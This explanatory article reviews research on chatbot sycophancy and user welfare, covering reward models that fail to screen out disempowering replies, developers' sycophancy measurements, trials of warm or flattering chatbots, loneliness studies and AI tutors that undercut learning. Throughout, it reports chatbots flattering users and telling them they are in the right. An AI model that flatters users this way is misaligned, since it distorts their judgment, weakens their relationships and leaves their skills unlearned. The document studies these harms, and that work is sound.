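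Developers don't have to train on raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested reward models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used different reward models to pick the best answer from groups of increasing size. A larger group gives the reward model more answers to choose from, and so more influence over the result. If a reward model tended to score disempowering replies higher than others, their share of the selected answers would rise as the groups grew.

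With a standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed. This is better than the thumbs-up data alone would suggest. But a reward model that always avoided disempowering replies lowered the share. Claude was therefore already producing better answers, and the standard model wasn't consistently choosing them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that labeled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies that were practically the same.

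Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may be misdirecting training, but they also offer another explanation, that many people may simply want to defer. Someone who asks Claude what to text an ex may want to be told, and may still be glad of it a year later. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they point out that adults sometimes choose to give authority to others. If users would endorse their deference on reflection, their thumbs-ups are accurate, and waiting longer for a rating wouldn't change much.

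A developer could try to separate these explanations by asking the same people to rate the conversation again once they knew how things had turned out. Their approval should fall if the first rating was a mistake and stay high if they wanted to defer. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written, which is evidence that their initial approval was a mistake. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, so their approval doesn't show which explanation is right.

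### Sycophancy after the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try new models before release and to give more weight to testers' impressions. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts also judged the new model safer, but that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid."

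OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so its scores do not show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

Anthropic estimated how often Claude was sycophantic in ordinary use when people sought personal guidance from it in March and April 2026. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Anthropic then used the findings to create training data for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on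 relationships, and it also improved in other areas.

The wider trend may be less encouraging. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, which compare only its own models on its own tests.

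A model that does well in new conversations can still fail to stop flattering the user once it has started. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than an earlier model, Opus 4.1, in long conversations with another AI playing the user. Anthropic then gave the models real conversations in which older versions of Claude might have been sycophantic, and had them continue as if they had written the earlier replies. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations that had clearly gone wrong, so the low figures may partly reflect cases with little to correct.

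Anthropic attributes the differences partly to a trade-off between warmth and frankness. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found in testing that users could see this as excessive. It therefore made Opus 4.5 push back less, and that model then corrected itself least often.

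## Do chatbots people enjoy improve their lives after weeks of use?

Users may prefer a chatbot that pushes back less even if it doesn't make them better off. Several research teams have tested this by comparing warmer or more flattering chatbots with cooler or franker ones. They usually made these versions by giving an existing model different instructions rather than training a new one. They recorded what people thought of the chatbot at the time, and many also measured mood, loneliness or relationships later.

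### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the largest of the trials with repeated conversations, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The earlier example of people enjoying a chatbot less while wanting AI companionship more comes from this trial. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

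The researchers used a steering vector to vary how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. A steering vector is a list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from a model's internal calculations as it writes. Adding it made the chatbot warmer, with more humor, simulated emotion and interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot with one of five levels of warmth. They also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table shows how much higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones. The first five measures use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

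| Measure | Lead of the warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful, whole month | 0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 (no clear difference) |

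Over the month, people came to find the warm versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones slightly more engaging. A developer who relied on the first session would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold, but would still have picked the version people preferred four weeks later. If warmth's lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, or a little over two weeks, but the trial ended before then.

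People liked moderate warmth best, and the warmest version put some of them off. When the researchers scored 100 other models on the same scale, the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the level people liked best.

Each week, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Agreement rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once.

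Sadness at parting isn't necessarily bad, since people also feel it when a good friend moves away, but Kirk and colleagues are concerned because they found no benefit to go with it. Participants felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warm versions. The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but this effect also shrank.

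The researchers measured emotional health by combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the warm and cold versions ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a gain as small as the 0.09 from giving up Facebook for four weeks is unlikely. For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, the upper end of the interval was 0.10, so warmth may have had a small benefit.

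The choice of topic mattered slightly more. People assigned to discuss their emotional lives found the conversations more engaging at first than people who debated policy did, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check for harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot once. The policy debaters had improved relative to this group, while those who discussed their feelings had not changed detectably. The researchers therefore suspect that the people who discussed their feelings missed out on a benefit more than they were directly harmed. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, so the comparison can't establish the effect of regular use.

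### When liking and wanting part ways

Kirk and colleagues also looked at whether each participant's liking (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and wanting (their sadness at parting from it) rose or fell over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing early signs of dependence. That figure covers everyone in the trial, including people with cold chatbots, and is less alarming than it seems because it is lower than chance would predict. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would have been in this group if the two changes were unrelated. In most people, wanting and liking rose or fell together. Some of the rise in wanting may also have come from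 knowing that the study was about to end.

The differences between the randomized groups are better evidence of a problem. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, which implies rates of roughly 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. The estimate was one more for every 11 people given a warm chatbot that discussed emotional topics instead of a cold one that discussed policy.

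One limit of the trial is that it used Llama 3.1 70B, an old model far smaller than the leading ones. The participants came from the general population and were paid for short conversations, so their results are weak evidence about people in crisis or people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours each night. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic in tests, so the effects of warmth are hard to separate from those of agreement.

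### Advice that people follow

A person may gain from discussing a problem without enjoying the conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,302 British adults, who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies or interests.

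Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received tips about hobbies. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 units lower than the control group on a combined measure of ten questionnaires about mood and well-being. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 units, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who judged the conversations by mood right afterward would have preferred the control group's hobby chats, though the difference didn't last. Perhaps people felt worse because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem.

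People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, by 0.11 units at the follow-up. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because people in the control group who followed tips about their hobbies also did better than those who didn't, by 0.17 units. As with the phone customers who accepted a new plan, the people who followed the advice or tips probably differed from the rest to begin with.

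The researchers also gave some of the chatbots personal details about the user. This slightly increased the share of users who followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised users' well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 units. These users still did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either was better off than people who didn't use one. Luettgau and colleagues measured how people felt, but someone can make a better career decision without feeling happier three weeks later. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies that would otherwise have reached 22 participants, about 1%. Symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse by the follow-up in around 6% to 8% of people, but this was just as common in the control group.

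### Flattery and the people around the user

In the earlier example, a flattering reply kept a woman from making up with her sister. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the immediate effect of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with either a flattering chatbot or one that did not automatically take their side.

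After eight exchanges, people in the flattering group rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Cheng and colleagues report in the 2025 preprint of the same research that people rated its replies 9% higher in quality. This fits the above-average ratings that Claude users gave to potentially disempowering conversations, but random assignment here shows that the flattery caused both the approval and the change in intentions.

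In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. A single flattering reply reduced their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. The effect was about as large when the reply sounded like a machine, and it did not clearly depend on whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human. Labeling chatbots as AI would therefore probably not protect users.

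Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation and did not follow up. Someone who felt justified then might still have apologized the next day, so the experiments show a harmful change in judgment but do not show that it damaged relationships.

In the three-week study mentioned earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the flattering one felt better and more understood after their conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

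People who used the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives, and the researchers tried to explain this by comparing how well participants felt understood by the chatbot and by other people. Those who used the neutral chatbot rated other people 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, while those who used the flattering one rated other people only 0.13 points higher. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in satisfaction, which suggests that human company seemed less rewarding when a chatbot offered nearly as much understanding. People who used the flattering chatbot were also almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends or family.

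The flattering and neutral groups did not differ on several other outcomes, including general mood and how well understood they felt by other people. The finding on social satisfaction is somewhat weaker because that measure was exploratory. Two ordinary commercial chatbots would probably differ less than these two did, because the researchers chose topics in which users were considering something unwise and used a second step to strip approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies. The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends, so a developer could not avoid them just by protecting isolated users.

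In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or make them less likely to consider that person's point of view. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results if flattery makes people feel more justified without making them think worse of the other person, which would be a milder harm than turning them against a friend.

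The two longest experiments on chatbot style also had different results on whether people keep feeling understood. That feeling grew slightly over three weeks with the flattering chatbot but declined over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Agreement may stay appealing for longer than displays of affection, although the teams also used different models and asked their questions at different intervals.

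### Five days of personalized advice

Besides flattering people, a chatbot can make them feel understood by remembering what they said. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of personalization at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in the first group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in the second, and no personal information in the third.

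In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful. Personalization made no clear difference to any of these ratings. A developer who added memory and saw approval rise over a week could mistakenly credit memory for an increase that came from people getting used to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had little effect on enjoyment and none on emotional or social health.

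After the five days, people whose chatbots had summaries of earlier conversations and people whose chatbots had no personal information were less comfortable asking friends or experts for advice than at the start. In the questionnaire group, comfort stayed about the same. The difference between the questionnaire group and the group without personal information was statistically clear for asking experts, but only marginal for asking friends.

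Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using a large file of personal data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a human adviser. They did not test this explanation. Their trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the fall in comfort may have come from spending five days on relationship problems. The fall is still in the same direction as the results on flattery, and it occurred among people whose chatbots had no instructions to flatter them.

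### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence that people benefit from chatbots they enjoy concerns loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated beforehand how much the chatbot would help, so a developer who relied on their predictions would have underestimated the benefit too.

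*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* also reports a week-long experiment comparing people who talked to a companion with a control group. The companion reduced loneliness consistently over the seven days. To find out why, the researchers compared it with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot. The results suggest that the companion's conversational skill and whether people feel heard both matter.

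Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger quotes, describes the result as causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". Feeling less alone every evening for a week is a real gain in felt well-being, even if it doesn't last. The experiment cannot show whether people would be less lonely a month later or after they stopped using the companion.

But in a longer trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Together with the one-week result, this could mean that each conversation brings some relief but doesn't change how lonely or connected a person is in general. There could also have been a small benefit or harm that the trial didn't detect.

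Some chatbots are designed to treat mental health problems, and they may do more lasting good than a companion or a general assistant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, cite research that found positive outcomes from chatbots built for psychological support. Luettgau and colleagues, however, note that researchers do not yet agree on how well these products work in the long term. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit, but they limit their conclusions to general-purpose AI, so their result is not evidence against a chatbot trained for therapy.

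### Are heavy users lonelier because of the chatbot?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The trial's best-known result does not come from these randomized comparisons.

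People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who used text. After adjusting for this time, Fang and colleagues found that people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The adjustment weakens the evidence because the voice itself affected how long people talked, so correcting for time means the groups are no longer strictly comparable. Still, people with the engaging voice used the chatbot longest and did not end up worse off. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics.

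The researchers also found that the people who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. They had not assigned anyone to heavy use, though, so they don't know whether it caused these outcomes. They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened during the month. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

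Over the trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Every participant had a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might have caused either change. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that emotional conversations are rare in ordinary use and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of its voice mode. An average over all users could therefore miss effects on the people who rely on ChatGPT most for company.

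For a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, and they reported lower well-being than other users. The difference was larger among those who used the app intensively or confided in it a lot. Among users in general, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so why people use the app may matter more than how much they use it.

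A survey like this can show which users are doing badly, but not whether the chatbot is the reason. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from the app, so low well-being may lead people to use companion chatbots. The survey also excluded people who had stopped using the app, whether it had helped them or made them miserable. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore suggests more about causes than the survey can support.

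Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier afterward. This pattern, which a one-time survey could not have detected, is consistent with loneliness and using chatbots for company each increasing the other. But a third factor, such as worsening health, could also produce it by making people lonelier and more likely to be at home with a chatbot.

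### First reactions and later outcomes

In the experiments, flattery caused the clearest harm. It made people less willing to repair a conflict and, over three weeks, slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Warmer chatbots showed no benefit to emotional health, and personal advice produced no lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Warmth also increased attachment, which is harmful if people give up something better to keep the chatbot, but these trials did not find that they had. Companion chatbots reduced loneliness after a conversation and over a week of use. Heavy use has not been proven to make people lonelier.

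None of the randomized trials lasted more than about four weeks, whereas the catalog company tracked its customers for 28 months. The researchers also did not compare chatbots trained on quick feedback with chatbots trained on later feedback. Their results show how warm or flattering replies affect people, but not how much of the chatbots' warmth or flattery comes from training on approval.

| Study | Duration | Immediate signal | Later outcome | Causal strength |
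|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm versions 11 points more engaging | Lead down to 4 points; more sadness at parting; no detectable difference in emotional or social health | Strong for warm against cold; weak for regular use against a single conversation |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Lower well-being after advice than after a hobby chat | No difference in well-being | Strong for advice against hobby chat |
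| Cheng and colleagues | One conversation | Flattery more trusted, but people less willing to repair a conflict | Not measured | Strong for immediate intentions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Flattery made people feel better and more understood | Slightly lower satisfaction with social life; same time with others | Strong, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Closeness and usefulness rose in every group | Less comfort asking people for advice in two of three groups | Strong for personalization; weak for chatbot use itself |
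| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 1 week | Less loneliness after a conversation | Relief continued through the week | Strong for short-term relief |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Some people saw the companion as humanlike | No significant effect on social health or relationships | Strong design, but can't exclude small effects |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Engaging voice used about 40% longer than text | Engaging voice no worse than text; heavy users lonelier | Moderate for voice and topic; weak for heavy use |
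| Zhang and colleagues | One survey | Not measured | Lower well-being among people seeking companionship | Correlation only |
| Study described by Hedrih | 12 months | Not measured | More loneliness after seeking company from chatbots | Correlation over time |

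## Does welcome help leave people less able to work alone?

The trials of warm and flattering chatbots mostly measured how people felt. A chatbot can also affect what people can do without it, and this section covers that part of user welfare. Suppose a student stuck on a geometry problem asks a chatbot for help. A complete solution finishes the homework and will probably get a thumbs-up. A hint leaves the student with ten more minutes of work, but people learn geometry by doing that work. Researchers have tested how complete solutions affect learning by giving people an AI assistant, taking it away and seeing what they could do alone.

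### Unlearned skills, lost skills and delegation

Someone who can't do a task without a chatbot may never have learned it, like a student who copies every proof, or may have lost the skill. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of airline pilots, whom US regulators advised to use the autopilot less so they could still fly by hand. Researchers can detect a failure to learn by testing beginners after a lesson, but to detect a loss they have to follow people who were already good at the task, probably for months or years.

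In other cases, delegating is not a problem. A shop owner who has a chatbot write a spreadsheet formula may never want to write one himself. Delegating becomes a problem when the person will need the skill later, whether for an exam, for work without AI or for checking what the AI did. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is concerned with checking, since programmers who supervise AI-written code have to be able to find its mistakes.

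### Better practice, worse tests

Bastani and colleagues ran their experiment at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to practice with only their notes and textbook, or to also have one of two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" had instructions to give hints but never the full solution. It also had the correct answers and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table shows estimated average scores out of 100.

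| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse on the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores. These estimates adjust for students' earlier grades and other factors. In a simple comparison of averages, students with GPT Base scored 3.5 points, or about 11%, lower on the exam than the control group, which is still statistically significant.

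Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a software library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. On a quiz afterward, without AI, this half scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the other half, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports a slightly wider gap in its summary, with scores of 50% and 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

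The assistant also sped the programmers up less than one might expect, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Those who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults. Some participants worked through a series of problems with help from GPT-5, which appeared in a sidebar and had been given each answer, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

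| Problems | People analyzed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying answers, so more weak students may have remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a pretest instead. The gap shrank to six points, or about one more missed problem for every five or six people, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear.

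The control group may have done better because they had just warmed up. They had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves, and one of the three test problems was identical to one of those. This is a simpler explanation than the loss of a skill these adults had learned years earlier. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist, and a student in a real exam would have more.

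In all three studies, people took the test right after the help ended, so the researchers can't say whether the gaps would last a week or grow over years of work. The gaps might shrink if, for example, students who fail a first exam after copying answers study differently for the next one. The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills, such as a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, comes from observing them rather than randomly assigning them to use AI.

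### Copying answers and asking for explanations

Bastani and colleagues considered whether GPT Base might have hurt exam scores by teaching students mistakes or by letting them copy its answers without thinking. When the researchers asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. On problems where its reasoning tended to be wrong, students did worse in practice but no worse on the matching exam problems, apparently because they had absorbed too little of the reasoning to be misled by it. A more accurate chatbot would therefore have raised practice scores further, but probably wouldn't have prevented the harm to exam scores.

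The other two studies also suggest that copying is the problem. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. In Shen and Tamkin's study, 12 programmers who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another 12 who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged about 69%, roughly the level of programmers without AI.

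But participants chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons may partly reflect differences that already existed between them. In the fractions experiment, 12% of the AI group said they had not used the AI at all. These people solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, even though their experience was almost the same. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of people who asked for hints.

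### Did people notice that they had learned less?

After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked the students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students with GPT Base had done worse than the control group, but their answers to these questions did not clearly differ from the control group's. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than the control group, but they had not. They also rated the practice session as more useful than the control group did.

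A developer who trained on these ratings would have missed the harm from GPT Base, but would have had no reason to prefer it to GPT Tutor, which withheld answers and was rated at least as highly. Asked how much exam time they would give up to have AI help, students who had used GPT Tutor offered 3.7 minutes more than the control group, and those who had used GPT Base offered 2.2 minutes more. So people don't always prefer the chatbot that does the work for them, at least in a classroom.

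Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged their own learning more accurately. Those who worked without AI reported learning more, and they did learn more. Some who used AI said that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Yet both groups enjoyed the task, and the AI group found it easier. A developer might have caught the loss by asking about learning, but would have missed it by asking only about enjoyment or ease.

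Liu and colleagues report how many problems people solved and skipped, but not how they rated the help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study with Connect Four puzzles, compared people's ratings of an AI assistant with their later performance. People who later struggled without the assistant and people who did well alone rated it about equally capable and easy to use. Those who struggled also thought they had performed better in the round with AI.

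Even people who notice a problem may not change what they do. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week study in which students trained by playing games. Some could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while for others the system decided when to give it. Many in the first group said that pressing the help button made training less rewarding, and they completed 24% fewer games. Still, their requests for help more than doubled, from about five per game in the first week. A developer who judged the button by how often students used it would have concluded that it was becoming more valuable.

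### Tutors used for weeks or months

Trials of AI tutors in real courses ran for longer, and several found gains. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Randomly chosen classes used Guided Learning, Gemini's tutoring mode, in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed it.

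These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in about 2% of its messages. Teachers said that students rushed to class for these lessons, so students here welcomed the help and learned from it.

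*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in remedial mathematics sessions used Khan Academy, an online program of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo set to coach them without giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the researchers estimate that a full year of active participation would raise scores by 0.14. These gains are about as large as those from Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

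Other trials in 2026 were more positive:

- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations from AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes. Students typically took the exams on paper under supervision.
- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors planned lessons and set practice problems as well as answering questions.
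- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor with British students preparing for science exams. Those assigned to the tutor averaged 13.95 marks, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. However, 31% of students never took the final test, and more of them were in the control group, which could have biased the result.

### Why the tutor trials disagree

The chatbots in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both mostly withheld answers, so their style of help can't explain the difference. One likely reason is how much students used them. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Gemini, and classes used it for about 15 hours in total on average. In Tennessee, students decided whether to open the tutor while they did their exercises. Nearly all tried it, but LA School Report quotes the researchers as saying "engagement was thin".

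The results also depend on what the chatbot lessons were compared with. Google and Fab AI compared theirs with standard teaching in a country where qualified teachers are scarce. Their lessons also included work in pairs and a class discussion, so Gemini may not explain all of the improvement. In Tennessee, students already had Khan Academy's exercises, which left less for a chatbot to add.

The two results are closer if we consider how strong the students were to begin with. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more, and the effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation in starting score. This implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below. The Tennessee trial enrolled low-performing students and found gains of 0.06 to 0.08. The tests and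 countries differ too much for an exact comparison, but weaker students may need more than a chatbot that relies on them to ask good questions.

### Would a study mode help?

ChatGPT and Claude now have modes meant for learning. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of GPT Base and GPT Tutor is the closest test of what such a mode can do, because they randomly assigned both. Students with GPT Tutor scored five points higher on the exam than students with GPT Base, so a developer can change what people learn by changing how a chatbot helps. But GPT Tutor also had correct solutions and advice from teachers, so the experiment doesn't prove that withholding answers caused the higher scores. GPT Tutor also only prevented a loss, since students who used it did no better than students who had no AI.

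*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes a chatbot's design from how the user and the AI divide the work in practice. Researchers have randomized the design but rarely the division of work. Good designs plausibly succeed by getting users to do more of the thinking, but nobody has directly shown this. The paper cites a 968-person trial that fits the idea. Participants practiced writing empathetic messages themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

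Bastani and colleagues' students also had unusually few ways to avoid the tutor. Staff made sure that they didn't open other websites, and practice scores counted toward their grades. Under these conditions, students sent more messages to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base. In Tennessee, students largely stopped using their tutor when it withheld answers, according to a summary on EdWorkingPapers, which hosts the study. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program that students were supposed to use for an hour a week but used for only two to five minutes.

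An ordinary chatbot user can leave a study mode at any time or open a rival chatbot. Even a rule against using AI may not stop people. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment service and record participants' screens.

Offering a study mode may therefore change little for most users. If one student in ten uses it and it raises their exam scores by five points, the average across all students rises by half a point. Even that could be too high, because the students who choose the mode may be the ones who would have asked for hints in an ordinary chat.

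To find out, a developer could make the study mode the default for a random half of the users who say they are studying, and leave the other half with the ordinary chatbot. Some weeks later, both groups would take a test without AI, including those who had switched the mode off.

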